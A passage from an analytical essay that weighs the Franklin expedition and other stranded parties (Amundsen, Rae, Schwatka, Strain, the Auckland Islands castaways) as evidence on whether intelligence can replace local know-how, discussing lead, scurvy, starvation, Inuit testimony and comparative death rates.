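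Swanston and colleagues found a way to investigate when the men took in lead. The body renews its bones throughout life by hollowing out small channels and filling them with fresh bone. Lead that a man swallowed in the Arctic should be concentrated in the newest fillings. Cementum, the outer coating of tooth roots, grows in layers that provide a similar record. The researchers mapped the lead in 14 pieces of bone and two teeth by scanning them with a very narrow X-ray beam, which makes lead atoms give off X-rays of a characteristic energy. Two of the bones came from Beechey Island, ten from King William Island and two from a Royal Navy cemetery in Antigua, in use from 1793 to 1822.

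One study tested three hypotheses about the crews' exposure to lead. One was that if the men absorbed a lot of lead on the voyage, those who lived longest should have had it more widely through their bones. But the men who died at Beechey Island in the first winter had much the same pattern as those who died about two years later. Nearly all the bone in a man who died within a year of sailing had formed before he left, so the Beechey Island sailors must have taken in much of their lead before the expedition.

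The researchers also expected lead to rise sharply in the bone and tooth layers that formed just before death. Those layers did contain lead, so the men were still taking it in on the voyage, but the level increased markedly in perhaps one bone and one tooth. Finally, the researchers expected Franklin's men to have more lead than other sailors of the period. But the bones from Antigua showed a similar pattern, and earlier measurements from the same cemetery reached 252 parts per million, higher than any from the expedition.

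Swanston and colleagues conclude that lead did not play a pivotal role, but their scans show only where lead lies, not how much there is, and two bones from Antigua are a small sample of the navy. Earlier measurements from Antigua averaged about 80 parts per million, well below the figure for King William Island, although the laboratories used different methods and different bones. Franklin's men may have carried somewhat more lead than other sailors, and it may have made some of them ill. But lead poorly explains the loss of both crews, because many other sailors lived with a great deal of it in their bones.

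Boyd and colleagues attribute the men's deaths to scurvy and starvation. In 2015, Mays, Maat and de Boer found no sign of scurvy in the bones, but that doesn't rule the disease out. Swanston and colleagues explain that past scurvy shows up in a skeleton only if the patient gets vitamin C again and new bone forms during recovery. Men who kept getting worse until they died would show no such sign. Scurvy affected the crews who went looking for Franklin, so it may well have affected his men too.

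The evidence for zinc deficiency comes from the nails of one man, John Hartnell. Christensen, McBeth and colleagues found that he was severely short of zinc and that his exposure to lead had fallen during the voyage. Millar and Bowman questioned whether one nail can establish a deficiency. Hartnell also died in the first winter, so his nails cannot show what was wrong with the men who left the ships in 1848.

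Other researchers have suggested tuberculosis and botulism, though Millar says there is no evidence that the expedition's tins carried botulism. In *Use your best endeavours to discover a sheltered and safe harbour* (2019), the archaeologists Park and Stenton blame poor nutrition from wintering in the pack ice, because similar expeditions that wintered near land lost few men.

### Starvation and the identified dead

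Many of the men were starving by the end, whatever illnesses they had. In Canadian Mysteries' *Hall Interviews Innookpoozhejook about tents, boats, bodies*, the Inuit witness In-nook-poo-zhee-jook described a large pile of human bones, broken open for the marrow, beside one of the boats, and boots with cooked human flesh in them. *Hall questions Eveeshuk about cannibalism* records that in 1869 a woman named Eveeshuk told the American explorer Charles Francis Hall that the flesh had been cut from many of the bodies.

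Such reports shocked many people in Europe, but the bones support them. In 1997 Anne Keenleyside found cut marks on nearly a quarter of the bones from one site at Erebus Bay. The cut bones came from at least four men. Some expedition bones also have "pot polish", a smoothness at the ends from rubbing against the side of a cooking pot. In *Cannibalism*, Byard (2023) associates broken and boiled bones with a late stage of starvation, when people have eaten the easily removed flesh and are searching for whatever is left.

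One of the cut bones was the jaw of James Fitzjames, who had written "All well". Researchers identified him by matching his DNA to a living descendant's, according to the University of Waterloo's *Another Franklin expedition crew member has been identified* (2024). Some of his companions must have outlived him and cut up his body despite his rank.

In 2026 the same team identified four more men. William Orren, David Young and John Bridgens of the *Erebus* all died at Erebus Bay. Harry Peglar of the *Terror* got 130 kilometres farther, and the papers found with him included poetry. None of the four shows signs of cannibalism, according to the University of Waterloo's *DNA matches identify four more sailors from Franklin expedition*. Six men have now been identified, and the team has DNA from at least 14 others, one of the researchers told National Geographic in *DNA reveals 4 lost men from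 the doomed Franklin polar expedition*. The identifications help show how far each man got, but not what anyone tried to learn on the way.

### Nineteen months on the ice

The men were in the area for about two years but spent very little of that time living off the land. From September 1846 to April 1848 they lived on board, at least 20 kilometres from the nearest shore, and ate the ships' stores. Those still alive in July 1848 had left the ships about three months earlier.

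While the men were on board, they had little chance to practise hunting on land. In *Too far from shore*, Park and Stenton explain that the pack ice was too dangerous to cross until it had frozen solid, and by then the days were short and most of the game had gone. Archaeologists have searched the island's north-west coast extensively and found only one of the expedition's campsites, though regular hunting parties would have left many more.

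Until the summer of 1847, the men expected the ice to release them, so they also had little reason to change how they lived. They then had eight or nine months before they abandoned ship. Much of that time was in winter darkness, and about twenty of them died during it.

Seal hunting is where the expedition comes closest to a fair test of whether intelligence can replace local know-how. Park and Stenton think there were ringed seals near the ships. British crews in the Arctic worked hard to get fresh meat, and rules rewarded successful hunters. More than a hundred men spent two winters there, but there is no sign that they learned to catch the seals, which fed the Netsilik. Citing Francis M'Clintock, whose search party found Fitzjames's note in 1859, Park and Stenton say that hunting at breathing holes was quite beyond the sailors' abilities.

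They may be right, but nobody knows whether the sailors tried to hunt this way. If they stood over seals' breathing holes for weeks and caught nothing, that would be good evidence that the technique is too hard to invent quickly, but if they hardly tried because they still had salt beef aboard, their failure is weak evidence about intelligence. A legible logbook from one of the wrecks might show which happened, and Park and Stenton hope that Parks Canada's divers will find one.

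Once the men left the ships, they badly needed to learn local survival skills, but they were in no state to do so. They had guns and plenty of ammunition, but there was little to shoot in early spring. They were dragging heavy boats, and many of them were probably already ill.

### Meetings with Inuit

There is no firm evidence that the crews met any Inuit while they were living on the ships. An old man at Pelly Bay told Hall about visiting white men on two ships, but these may have belonged to an earlier expedition. *Iggiarâjuk's Testimony on the Franklin Party* (Rasmussen 1931) records a story that the Danish explorer Knud Rasmussen heard about two brothers who were out sealing north-west of King William Island one spring. They saw "a large black mass" far out on the ice, which proved to be a ship. Netsilik hunters did sometimes go that way, but occasional hunting trips would not have given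 the sailors neighbours who could teach them to hunt.

The best-documented meeting took place on the island's west coast after the men abandoned ship. Several Inuit families were hunting seals there when one man saw something white in the distance and hoped it was a bear, according to Rhode Island College's *Inuit Testimony About Franklin*. It was Crozier's party, about 40 or 45 men with two sledges, one carrying a boat. Four families camped near them. *Hall's Summary Letter to Grinnell* dates the meeting to late July 1848.

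Crozier tried to explain that the ice had destroyed his ship and that his men were dying, but the Inuit understood him fully only later. In the tent of a man named Ow-wer, he ate a piece of raw seal about the size of two fingertips, according to Canadian Mysteries' *Hall visits with Inuit*. Rasmussen recorded another account from a man whose father had met some of the survivors. *The deep footprints of tired men*, in Nunatsiaq News, quotes his testimony that his father's people "would willingly have helped the white men, but could not understand them". The two groups used signs, and the sailors pointed south to show that they wanted to go home overland. The man placed the meeting before the swans arrived in spring, so it was probably well before July.

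Hall heard Inuit accounts about twenty years after the events, and Rasmussen heard his more than fifty years after that, so the dates and details are uncertain. But the testimony has held up well. The crew's bones confirmed the reports of cannibalism, and stories about an abandoned ship near O'Reilly Island helped searchers find the *Erebus* in 2014.

Some Inuit accounts suggest that the expedition ended later than is usually thought. According to Canadian Mysteries' *Twentieth and Twenty-First Century Searches for Franklin*, people told the writer Dorothy Eber that one of the ships, with some of the men, may have wintered at islands off the west coast of King William Island. If so, a few men may have had more time to learn and more Inuit nearby to learn from. Inuit also reported one body aboard the *Erebus*, but Stenton classes this report as unconfirmed.

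Cavell (2009), in *Going native in the north*, points out that there is no direct evidence for the popular explanation that the British were too proud to learn from Inuit, because no detailed records from the expedition have been found. The testimony describes Crozier sitting in a tent and eating what his hosts gave him, which hardly suggests contempt. As with Burke and Wills, the lack of a common language was a serious obstacle. Unlike King at Cooper Creek, Crozier also had some forty men with him, and four families could not have fed that many for long.

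### How many people the island could feed

Boyd and colleagues describe King William Island as rich in animals and note that the Netsilik name for its main harbour, Uqsuqtuuq, means "lots of fat". The Netsilik found enough to eat there for centuries, but they lived in small groups and moved with the seasons. They speared fish in high summer, hunted caribou later in the year and lived on seals in winter.

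The Arviligjuarmiut, a related group east of the island, had 54 members, including children, and spent one winter of sealing in three separate settlements, according to Rasmussen (1931), *Rasmussen on Arviligjuarmiut*. Crozier's party of 105 was almost twice as large, and nearly all its members were grown men doing heavy work.

If each man needed 3,500 kilocalories a day and a ringed seal supplied between 100,000 and 200,000 in meat and blubber, the party would have had to catch roughly two to four seals every day, and more if they burned blubber for light and to melt ice for drinking water. Even expert hunters would struggle to keep that up from one camp, because each catch might take hours of waiting and they would soon use up the seals nearby.

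The Netsilik depended on a much larger area than the island. They sometimes spent several years on journeys to Hudson Bay and the Thelon River to get knives, needles and wood, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Netsilik Inuit*. They also went hungry at times, even decades after they got firearms. *Up Here* magazine describes a Netsilik man born at a seal-hunting camp in the famine year of 1959, whose mother was too hungry to produce milk.

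A group of 105 men who stayed together would probably have starved even if they had all hunted as well as the Netsilik. Their best chance would have been to split into small parties, spread out over hundreds of kilometres and make the ships' remaining food last until they were catching enough. Some of them would probably have lived, so the limits of the land can explain most of the deaths but not all of them.

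### If the men had little chance to learn

The expedition is still good evidence that local know-how mattered. Inuit families without the navy's guns or tinned food were catching seals on the same coast where the sailors were starving. This contrast suggests that courage, discipline and the best equipment of the day were not enough to live in the Arctic.

The expedition is much weaker evidence that intelligence could not have supplied the missing know-how. A fair test would have required healthy men who were close to game and had a good reason to experiment. While the men were fairly healthy, they had food and expected to sail away. By the time they had to live off the land, they were weak and on the move. Their failure to catch seals from the ships could be an important exception, but only if they seriously tried to hunt them.

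Comparing Franklin's expedition with Amundsen's cannot isolate the effect of learning from the Netsilik, because Amundsen's crew was also much smaller and wintered in a harbour instead of out in the pack ice. Even if all 129 of Franklin's men had wintered in that harbour with Netsilik teachers, they would still have had to find far more food than Amundsen's crew did.

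## Death rates across many Arctic expeditions

Everyone who sailed on from Greenland with Franklin died, but most of the men on the dozens of other nineteenth-century Arctic expeditions came home. The disaster's value as evidence about intelligence depends partly on how often similar crews died. Park and Stenton compared Franklin's expedition with other Royal Navy expeditions of the same period. The economist Jonathan Karpoff made a broader count of government and private expeditions over ninety years.

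### Ordinary losses in the Royal Navy

In the early 1830s, about 1.38% of the men in the Royal Navy died each year from wounds, accidents or illness. Park and Stenton report that six naval expeditions that wintered in the Arctic between 1819 and 1855, using much the same technology and methods as Franklin's, lost an average of 1.67% of their men a year, and the worst of them lost 2.97%. On average, wintering in the Arctic was therefore only slightly more dangerous than naval service in general.

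Franklin carried food for three years. Over that time, five of his 129 men would have died at the navy's ordinary death rate, six or seven at the average Arctic rate, and eleven or twelve at the worst Arctic rate.

The navy's figures should be treated with some caution. According to Millar, the medical journal *The Lancet* accused the Admiralty in 1838 of understating deaths almost sixfold by counting only men who died in naval hospitals. The 1.38% comes from a new statistical report that the Admiralty was preparing at the time. The Arctic average is close to that figure, but it is based on the crews of particular voyages and does not depend on the report.

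Park and Stenton (2019) note that some other expeditions of the time stayed in the Arctic considerably longer than Franklin's and lost few men. At the average death rate for Arctic expeditions, Franklin's crews would have lost only about 11 men in five years. They lost 24 in less than three years, before they left the ships.

At least one crew that came home had a narrow escape, as Millar recounts. Robert M'Clure's ship, HMS *Investigator*, spent three winters in the ice, and its crew were starving and had scurvy and dropsy (swelling from fluid) by the time Edward Belcher's expedition rescued them. Without Belcher, M'Clure might have lost nearly as large a share of his men as Franklin did.

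### Too far from land to hunt

The death rate among Franklin's men rose sharply in the third year. Three men died in the first year, and the message "All well" suggests that few more died in the second. In the third year, 21 of the remaining 126 or so died. That is one man in six, ten times the average yearly rate on the other Arctic voyages. Park and Stenton argue that any explanation has to account for why the crews stayed in ordinary health for two years and then died much faster than crews who spent longer in the Arctic.

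Researchers found that one important difference between Franklin's expedition and the others was where the ships spent the winter. Naval crews normally wintered in a harbour and went ashore to hunt and fish from autumn to spring. Some expeditions brought in thousands of pounds of meat and fish this way. Franklin's men also hunted during their first winter, and searchers later found their hunting camps at Beechey Island. But Franklin's men spent the next two winters in the pack ice, and by the time they left the ships they had gone about 21 months with very little fresh food.

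Park and Stenton suspect that many of the men had beriberi, the thiamine deficiency that may also have weakened Burke and Wills. The navy carried lemon juice against scurvy but had no remedy for a lack of thiamine, which breaks down in stored food. In the early twentieth century, poor fishing families in Newfoundland spent their winters eating mainly white flour, biscuits, salt meat and salt cod. By late spring many had beriberi, and between 11 and 20 people died of it each year. Most of the others recovered by early summer, when they had fresh food again. Franklin's crews had no such supply of fresh food in the summer of 1847. Beriberi starts with pain and weakness in the legs, which could help explain why so many men got no farther than Erebus Bay and Terror Bay.

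The pack-ice explanation fits the timing well, but the case for beriberi is weaker. The Newfoundlanders fell ill after several months on stored food, while Franklin's men reported that all was well after most of a year. Naval rations may have contained more thiamine, or the officer who wrote the note may not have thought sore legs worth mentioning. Park and Stenton infer the disease from the men's diet and the timing of the deaths, so beriberi remains a plausible guess. Their comparison includes only one expedition that spent two winters so far from land, so anything else peculiar to that expedition would fit the deaths equally well.

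*The Lancet* reached a similar conclusion in 1859. It drew on the experience of Arctic doctors and naval officers, and blamed the Admiralty for letting the crews become trapped in the ice, which ruined their diet and then their health. The journal had been attacking the Admiralty for more than twenty years and was not neutral, but Millar thinks its reasoning is sound.

If Park and Stenton are right, a lack of local know-how does not explain why Franklin lost so many more men than the other naval expeditions. All the crews, including his, relied on naval methods, and none lived as the Netsilik did. The other crews could usually get fresh food with guns and nets because they were close to land. Franklin had lost that source of food, so local know-how would have mattered more to him. His men might have had fresh meat beside the ships if they had known how to hunt seals through the ice.

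### Government and private expeditions

*Public versus Private Initiative in Arctic Exploration* (Karpoff, 2001) compares 35 government expeditions with 57 private ones that set out between 1818 and 1909 to find the North-West Passage, reach the North Pole or make other discoveries. The government expeditions had more money, but they lost more ships and men, and their crews had worse health. Private expeditions made most of the major discoveries.

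The University of Washington published figures from an earlier version of the study in 1999, when the sample had 56 private expeditions. An average of 5.9 men died on each government expedition and 0.9 on each private one. More than half of the government expeditions that went by ship lost a ship, compared with fewer than a quarter of the private ones. Among expeditions that lasted more than a year, severe scurvy affected 47% of the government ones and 13% of the private ones.

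Government expeditions might have done worse because they attempted harder things. Karpoff tested this and other explanations using regressions, which estimate the effect of one factor while holding others constant. According to antidismal's *Public v's private performance* (2009), he accounted for each expedition's aims, country of origin, decade and leader's earlier Arctic experience. Private expeditions still did better on nearly every measure, including deaths, scurvy and ships lost. Karpoff also argued that if governments had simply taken bigger risks, they should have made a bigger share of the discoveries, but they did not.

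Karpoff's own explanation concerns leadership and incentives. The people who came up with the idea for an expedition led it in 77% of private cases and 26% of government ones, according to AIER, a free-market research institute. Government leaders often carried out somebody else's plans. Adolphus Greely, an American army officer, abandoned his base in the far north on a date set by his superiors. Nineteen of his party starved, and a relief expedition found only six alive in 1884. Karpoff attributes the deaths to Greely's obedience to those orders.

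### How much of the difference is Franklin?

An average of 5.9 deaths across 35 expeditions comes to about 206 deaths. If these include Franklin's 129 men, his expedition accounts for more than three-fifths of the total.

Karpoff's average almost certainly includes the deaths on Franklin's expedition. The voyage had government money, set out in 1845 and was looking for the North-West Passage, so it meets all of Karpoff's conditions, and AIER names it as an example of the public tragedies in his study. However, the University of Washington's summary does not list the deaths by expedition. If the average does include Franklin's expedition, leaving out his and then Greely's changes it as follows.

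| Expeditions | Number | Approximate deaths | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 35 | 206 | 5.9 |
| Government, without Franklin | 34 | 77 | 2.3 |
| Government, without Franklin or Greely | 33 | 58 | 1.8 |
| Private | 56 | 50 | 0.9 |

Without Franklin's expedition, the government average falls from more than six times the private average to about two and a half times. If Karpoff had somehow already left the expedition out, adding Franklin's men would raise the government average to 9.3. An economist judging how well governments ran expeditions has good reason to count these deaths, but the average of 5.9 is a poor guide to a typical government voyage.

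Even the smaller gap may exaggerate the difference in risk to each man. These are deaths per expedition, and government expeditions tended to be larger. A party of a hundred that loses two men has more deaths than a party of ten that loses one, although its death rate is only a fifth as high. Large expeditions with several ships also have more chances to lose a ship. The scurvy figures are more convincing because they give the share of expeditions affected, so Franklin's expedition can shift the government figure by only a few percentage points.

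### Did Inuit methods save lives?

Both kinds of expedition consisted mostly of outsiders, and there is no reason to think that private explorers were more intelligent. If they survived better because they copied Inuit methods, Karpoff's figures would be good evidence that local know-how matters.

Karpoff thinks copying was part of the reason. In a longer summary of the study, quoted in Downsizing Government's *Private Science vs. Government Science* (2015), he says government expeditions were slow to learn about clothing, diet, shelter, travel and the best size for a party. According to AIER, private leaders closely studied what earlier explorers had done and learned the value of Inuit clothing, shelters and ways of travelling overland.

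By 1875, explorers had been documenting the advantages of dog sleds and snowshoes for decades. George Nares, who led a British naval expedition that year, followed military regulations instead and did very badly on land. A photograph described by Fort Conger, a website about the region's history, shows one of his men in the navy's standard wool and cotton. Nares could have read about better methods before he left home, so his failure shows how an institution can ignore available know-how, but it is little evidence of how hard the methods would have been to invent.

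The regressions compare expeditions by who paid for them. The controls that antidismal lists do not include whether the men wore furs, drove dogs or hired Inuit hunters, so the regressions do not isolate the effect of these methods. Private expeditions also had more committed leaders, who could change their own plans. Any of these things could have kept men alive, and a leader keen enough to learn from Inuit was probably careful in other ways too.

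In 1898 William Wakeham, a doctor, remarked that "native clothing" had greatly reduced deaths among European whalers on Baffin Island, according to Fort Conger. The whalers did the same job before and after they changed their clothes, so this is a better comparison than one between different kinds of expedition. But it is one observer's remark, without death rates, and other conditions on the whaling grounds may have improved over the same years.

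### The expeditions people remember

Writers remember Franklin, Greely, and Burke and Wills because most or all of their men died. A voyage that spent two uneventful winters in a harbour and brought nearly everyone home alive is much less likely to appear in a book about human evolution. This creates selection bias, because the outcome partly determines which cases people collect.

Suppose a hundred crews ran out of food and ten of them died. A list of famous disasters would include only those ten. The list would be the same if those ten were the only crews that ever ran out of food, but the death rate would then be 100% instead of 10%. Adding more disasters to the list would not help distinguish the two cases, because that requires counting the crews that ran out of food and survived.

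*The Type and Number of Expeditions in the Franklin Search, 1847-1859* found two dozen different totals for the number of expeditions in 49 books and articles on the search for Franklin, ranging from 17 to more than 70. Its own total is 36: 20 that searched, 11 that carried supplies, one relief expedition and four that also had another purpose.

Selecting only failed expeditions most weakens the claim that capable outsiders generally die where locals thrive, because a count of failures means little without a count of successes. Boyd and colleagues come close to making this claim when they say that history has repeated the lost-explorer experiment many times. Selection does less to weaken the modest claim that intelligence alone is not enough, because a few crews that starved after a fair chance to learn would support it however many others survived.

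### Ships as a portable culture

A defender of the lost-explorer argument has a good reply to the low death rates. The naval crews who came home survived because they brought their way of life with them, in wooden ships full of food, fuel, tools and medicine, not because they worked out how to live in the Arctic. No sailor on board could have invented all of that. Ships and stores are products of cumulative culture, so these voyages did not test unaided intelligence any more than a Netsilik family's winter did.

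The navy also passed on its Arctic methods from one voyage to the next. According to Parks Canada's *Who's who in the Franklin expedition*, Francis Crozier, who led Franklin's men off the ships, had gone to the Arctic in 1821 under William Edward Parry, one of the most successful explorers of the time, who refined many of the navy's practices. The navy borrowed from other peoples as well. Franklin's stores included tinned pemmican, a mixture of dried meat and fat that Europeans had learned to make from Indigenous North Americans.

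Some naval practices worked for reasons that nobody on board understood. Sailors drank lemon juice without knowing about vitamin C. Franklin's orders told him to find a harbour where the ships could stay "in security for the winter", so the stated reason was the ships' safety. If Park and Stenton are right, wintering in a harbour also protected the crew's health by keeping them near game. Someone who knew only the official reason might think that strong ships with plenty of food could risk a winter in the pack. Boyd and colleagues expect to find this sort of causal opacity in inherited practices, though naval officers did know that fresh meat kept their men healthy and that harbours made hunting easier.

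The reply weakens the lost-explorer argument, because it means that know-how from one place can substitute for know-how from another. Crews who could not build a good snow house or catch a seal through the ice lived in the Arctic for years at close to the navy's normal death rate. They depended on their stores lasting or on somebody coming to fetch them, and they were not raising children there. Still, they lacked Inuit know-how in particular, and they usually managed without it for a visit of a few years.

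Most of the crew usually survived even when an expedition lost a ship. More than half of Karpoff's ship-based government expeditions lost at least one ship, yet government expeditions other than Franklin's averaged only about two deaths each. Crews could often turn to another ship, a depot or a rescue party, as M'Clure's did. Their survival is therefore much better evidence of how well the navy's support worked than of how well sailors could improvise.

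The expeditions that matter most for the argument are those that lost this support and had to feed themselves. Neither Park and Stenton nor Karpoff counts them separately. Franklin's and Greely's parties belong in this group, and most of their men died. A fair count would include every crew that lost its ship or stayed longer than planned, even those that never went hungry. Counting only the crews that ran out of food would leave out any that succeeded in hunting well enough to make their stores last until help arrived.

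## Stranded people who lived, and communities that lost skills

Most of the naval crews came home because their stores lasted or another ship fetched them, so their survival is little evidence of what an outsider must know to live in a place. Other outsiders lived for months or years mainly on what they caught. A few had local teachers, one party ignored the advice it got, and some landed where there was nobody to ask.

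### Amundsen on King William Island

In September 1903 Roald Amundsen anchored the *Gjøa* in a bay on the south coast of King William Island. He and his six companions stayed for almost two years to locate the north magnetic pole. Boyd and colleagues, who contrast his crew with Franklin's, write that he learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds.

The crew would probably have survived without the lessons. Their ship carried food and equipment for five years, according to Amundsen's *The North West Passage* (1908). They did not expect to meet any Inuit, and had piled 100 reindeer carcasses on deck by the time five hunters reached the harbour in late October. If each carcass gave 40 kilograms of meat, each man had about 570 kilograms, or a kilo and a half a day for a year, less whatever the dogs ate. At that rate, the same meat would have fed the 105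 men who left Franklin's ships for less than a month.

The crew gained mainly the ability to travel in winter from their neighbours. Their tents were too cold below −30°C, and they planned to sledge in far colder weather. Amundsen came to think Inuit clothing was far better than European clothing, provided a man wore nothing else. Wool next to the skin soaks up sweat and stays wet, whereas loose reindeer skins let air circulate and dry quickly. He and his second in command had tried dressing skins themselves, but Inuit visitors laughed at the results. After that he bought dressed skins, at first for one sewing needle each. According to the Fram Museum's *The Gjøa Expedition (1903-1906)*, the crew also obtained complete outfits, so in this case they acquired the product of local know-how more than the know-how itself.

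Amundsen's crew did learn to build snow houses. An older man named Teraiu, from a neighbouring group that Amundsen calls the Ogluli, spent the winter beside the ship with his wife and son. In the first two months of 1904, four of the crew went out with him to practise. They watched at first, then took turns, and eventually could build a hut for four in about an hour and a half. One of them, Helmer Hansen, became very good at it. The hardest part was finding the right snow. Inuit builders probed for it with a staff of reindeer horn, and Amundsen admits that his men never became really proficient at this. According to the Fram Museum, none of them built well enough to give up tents.

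They could also miss a step after weeks of watching. Amundsen promised their teacher, Teraiu, a large knife for a snow house big enough to hold two loaded sledges. The hut took four hours to build and fell in the next day. Amundsen later learned that the builders should have heated it from inside to make the snow set, and he suspected Teraiu of keeping quiet in the hope of earning another knife. Teraiu blamed movement in the ice underneath, and Amundsen thought he might be right.

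The crew solved some problems without a teacher. Two of the men came up with nearly the same design for a tent door that kept out drifting snow. They sewed the mouth of a sack around the entrance, cut a hole in the bottom to crawl through, and tied it shut from inside. Amundsen had never seen another door that worked. The crew did worse at feeding the dogs. Seven of the best died before Christmas, and Amundsen concluded only then that a diet of lean reindeer meat had probably given them too little fat. A man can find out in one night whether a tent door works, but a bad diet may take months to kill, and by then several other causes are possible. Wills faced much the same difficulty with nardoo.

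Amundsen had other advantages over Franklin besides a small crew and a harbour. His men carried magazine rifles, while Franklin's had to reload their guns through the muzzle. He had studied the accounts of earlier expeditions, and according to the Fram Museum, Franklin search parties had made most of the region south of 75° N known by the 1860s. He gave his little petroleum engine much of the credit for completing the passage.

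All seven men survived both winters on the island. Gustav Wiik fell ill and died in the third winter, after the ship had moved on towards Alaska. One death among seven men in three years is a higher rate than the navy's average in the Arctic, but in so small a crew, a single death from illness changes the rate greatly.

### Rae and Schwatka

John Rae relied on hunting much more than Amundsen did. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *John Rae* reports that he spent ten years as a surgeon at the Hudson's Bay Company's post at Moose Factory and gave most of his time there to learning local customs. His teachers were Cree, and the same article reports that his contemporaries considered him one of the best snowshoe travellers of his day.

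In June 1846 he left for the Arctic coast with ten company men and two small boats. Two Inuit interpreters, Ooligbuck and his son William, joined them at Churchill. They were away for about 15 months. At Repulse Bay they spent the weeks before winter hunting, fishing and gathering a bog plant for fuel, which made them largely self-sufficient, according to the Dictionary of Canadian Biography. They were the first exploring party to winter on land on the Arctic coast.

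Rae had learned much about travel and game in ten years among the Cree, but the Cree live in forest country, and Repulse Bay has no trees. He built a stone house with walls two feet thick, three glass windows and a roof made from the boats' oars and masts. Indoor temperatures fell to −25°C, according to *Fort Hope, located on the North Pole River*. The Spectator, reviewing Rae's narrative in 1850, described men who lit a fire only to cook, eventually just once a day, although they had bought oil from Inuit. They took their clothes to bed to dry them, and later also took bladders of snow to melt for drinking water. When Rae came back in 1853, he lived in a snow house.

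The stone house is a small example of an intelligent outsider applying know-how from somewhere else. Thick walls make sense where firewood is plentiful, but without a fire, a small snow house warmed by bodies and a lamp works better. Rae's party still survived the winter, so his general skill in hunting and travelling was enough to make up for the poor choice of house.

Rae was also an unusual man. *John Rae (1813-1893)* describes him as a crack shot who set lasting records for speed and endurance on snowshoes. He and his ten hardy company men might have done well with methods that would have failed an average naval crew.

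Frederick Schwatka, an American cavalry lieutenant, went furthest in living as Inuit did. He landed on the north-west side of Hudson Bay in the summer of 1878 to look for Franklin's records, and he and three other outsiders spent the winter there among Inuit. In April 1879 they set out for King William Island with about a dozen Inuit men, women and children, some forty dogs and roughly a month's food. Over nearly a year they travelled more than 3,000 miles and shot over 500 caribou, and all of them came back.

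Schwatka's men wore furs, slept in snow houses and ate what the hunters brought in, on the same island where Franklin's sailors had starved. This is the clearest evidence in these cases that Europeans and Americans could live there with the right know-how around them. But the four outsiders did not have to master all of it, because they were travelling with families who already knew how to build, sew and drive dogs, and an Inuit hunter named Toolooah supplied much of the meat. They also had breech-loading rifles, which made caribou hunting much easier than it had been for the Netsilik with bows.

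### Small parties and willing pupils

The three successful leaders all took few people. The table compares them with Franklin and counts only the outsiders in each party.

| Expedition | Outsiders | Food at the start | Where the local skills came from | Outsiders who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin, 1845–48 | 129 | Three years' stores | No known teachers | 129 |
| Rae, 1846–47 | 11 | Some stores, then mostly game and fish | Ten years near the Cree, two Inuit interpreters | None |
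| Schwatka, 1878–80 | 4 | About a month's food for the long sledge journey | A winter with Inuit, then Inuit companions throughout | None |
| Amundsen on the island, 1903–05 | 7 | Five years' stores | Visits, trade and two months of lessons | None |

A small party needs less game and is easier to teach. Teraiu could take four men out after breakfast and correct each of them. An Inuit family could take in one or two strangers for a winter, as the Yandruwandha took in John King. Amundsen had other reasons for keeping his party small. The Fram Museum mentions his shortage of money and his belief that every man should have enough to do.

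Separating the effect of party size from that of local learning would require a small party that had no teachers or a large one that had many. Greely's party of 25 men was small by naval standards, and most of them starved, so small size alone did not ensure survival. No large expedition lived for years as guests of Inuit, probably because none could have.

Willingness to learn, a popular explanation for the difference, is easy to overrate. Cavell studied British newspapers and magazines from the years when Franklin was missing. In the early 1850s most magazine writers believed his men had gone to live as Inuit did. She concludes that there was no stigma in doing so when survival required it. The writers knew nothing about what had happened on the ships, but they would hardly have suggested this so readily if their readers had found it shameful.

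Amundsen was not a particularly respectful pupil either. He sometimes calls his Inuit neighbours savages, and he went to meet the first five of them with two companions and loaded rifles, expecting an attack. A greeting he remembered from a book by an earlier explorer, Francis M'Clintock, broke the tension. The crew had learned another greeting from Heinrich Klutschak, who had travelled with Schwatka. So they had inherited some know-how about Inuit before they met any.

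He also had needles, knives, wood and empty tins to offer the groups who visited the *Gjøa*, who had almost no iron or steel. Teraiu did nothing without payment, though a three-foot plank would satisfy him. The ship stayed in one place, so people could come back month after month and the two sides could build a shared vocabulary. Crozier's men had plenty of metal too, but they were only passing through. Unwillingness describes Burke, who drove away the people bringing him fish, far better than it describes Crozier.

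### Strain's crossing of Darien

In 1854 Isaac Strain, a lieutenant in the United States Navy, led an expedition to look for a canal route across the Isthmus of Darien, in what is now Panama. The Cuna people who lived there warned him about his route, but he and his party of 27 went on towards the Pacific.

They soon ran short of food. When their fish-hook broke, they could not make another that worked, and they failed to make usable spears, fish traps or canoes, all of which the Cuna made routinely. They fired guns to keep separated groups in touch, but nobody heard the shots because the sharp crack of a gun does not carry far through dense forest. The Cuna used drums, whose low notes carry much farther.

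The men searched for food by trial and error and repeatedly poisoned themselves with plants and animals, including a toxic toad. Most of them stayed alive on palm nuts, which left them badly constipated and contained acid that damaged their teeth. Six men died of hunger or poisoning. A British survey party with Cuna canoes and guides rescued the other 21.

For proponents of the lost-explorer argument, Darien is a much better example than the Arctic because nobody needs a fur parka or a snow house there. Human ancestors foraged in warm climates for about two million years, and monkeys were living in the forest there without tools. If people could work out how to feed themselves anywhere, a tropical forest with rivers full of fish seems a likely place.

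The men failed to replace a broken fish-hook, although they knew how one worked and what shape it should have. They did not know how to make one from the materials they had, and understanding the principle was not enough to work it out. This is stronger evidence about the limits of reasoning than the nardoo case, in which the explorers lacked a fact that no chemist of the time could have given them.

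Still, the ordeal lasted only about two months, and the party spent it trying to get out of the forest. Because they were walking every day, the men could not watch a fishing spot for a week or improve a trap that caught nothing. They did discover one food that kept most of them alive, though it harmed them. The most serious mistake came earlier, when Strain disregarded what the Cuna told him about the route, advice he could have followed without any skill with spears.

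### Two wrecks on one island

Castaways on an uninhabited island provide a cleaner test of improvisation, because there is no local advice for them to take or refuse. Two ships' crews were stranded this way within months of each other on the Auckland Islands, nearly 500 kilometres south of New Zealand. The islands are cold, wet and very windy, though much milder than the Arctic.

On 3 January 1864 the schooner *Grafton* ran onto the rocks in a harbour at the southern end of the main island. All five men got ashore. They had food for only a few weeks, but they had a gun, a few tools, and a wreck close enough to strip for timber, canvas and iron. The captain, Thomas Musgrave, kept a journal, and the mate, François Raynal, later wrote a memoir.

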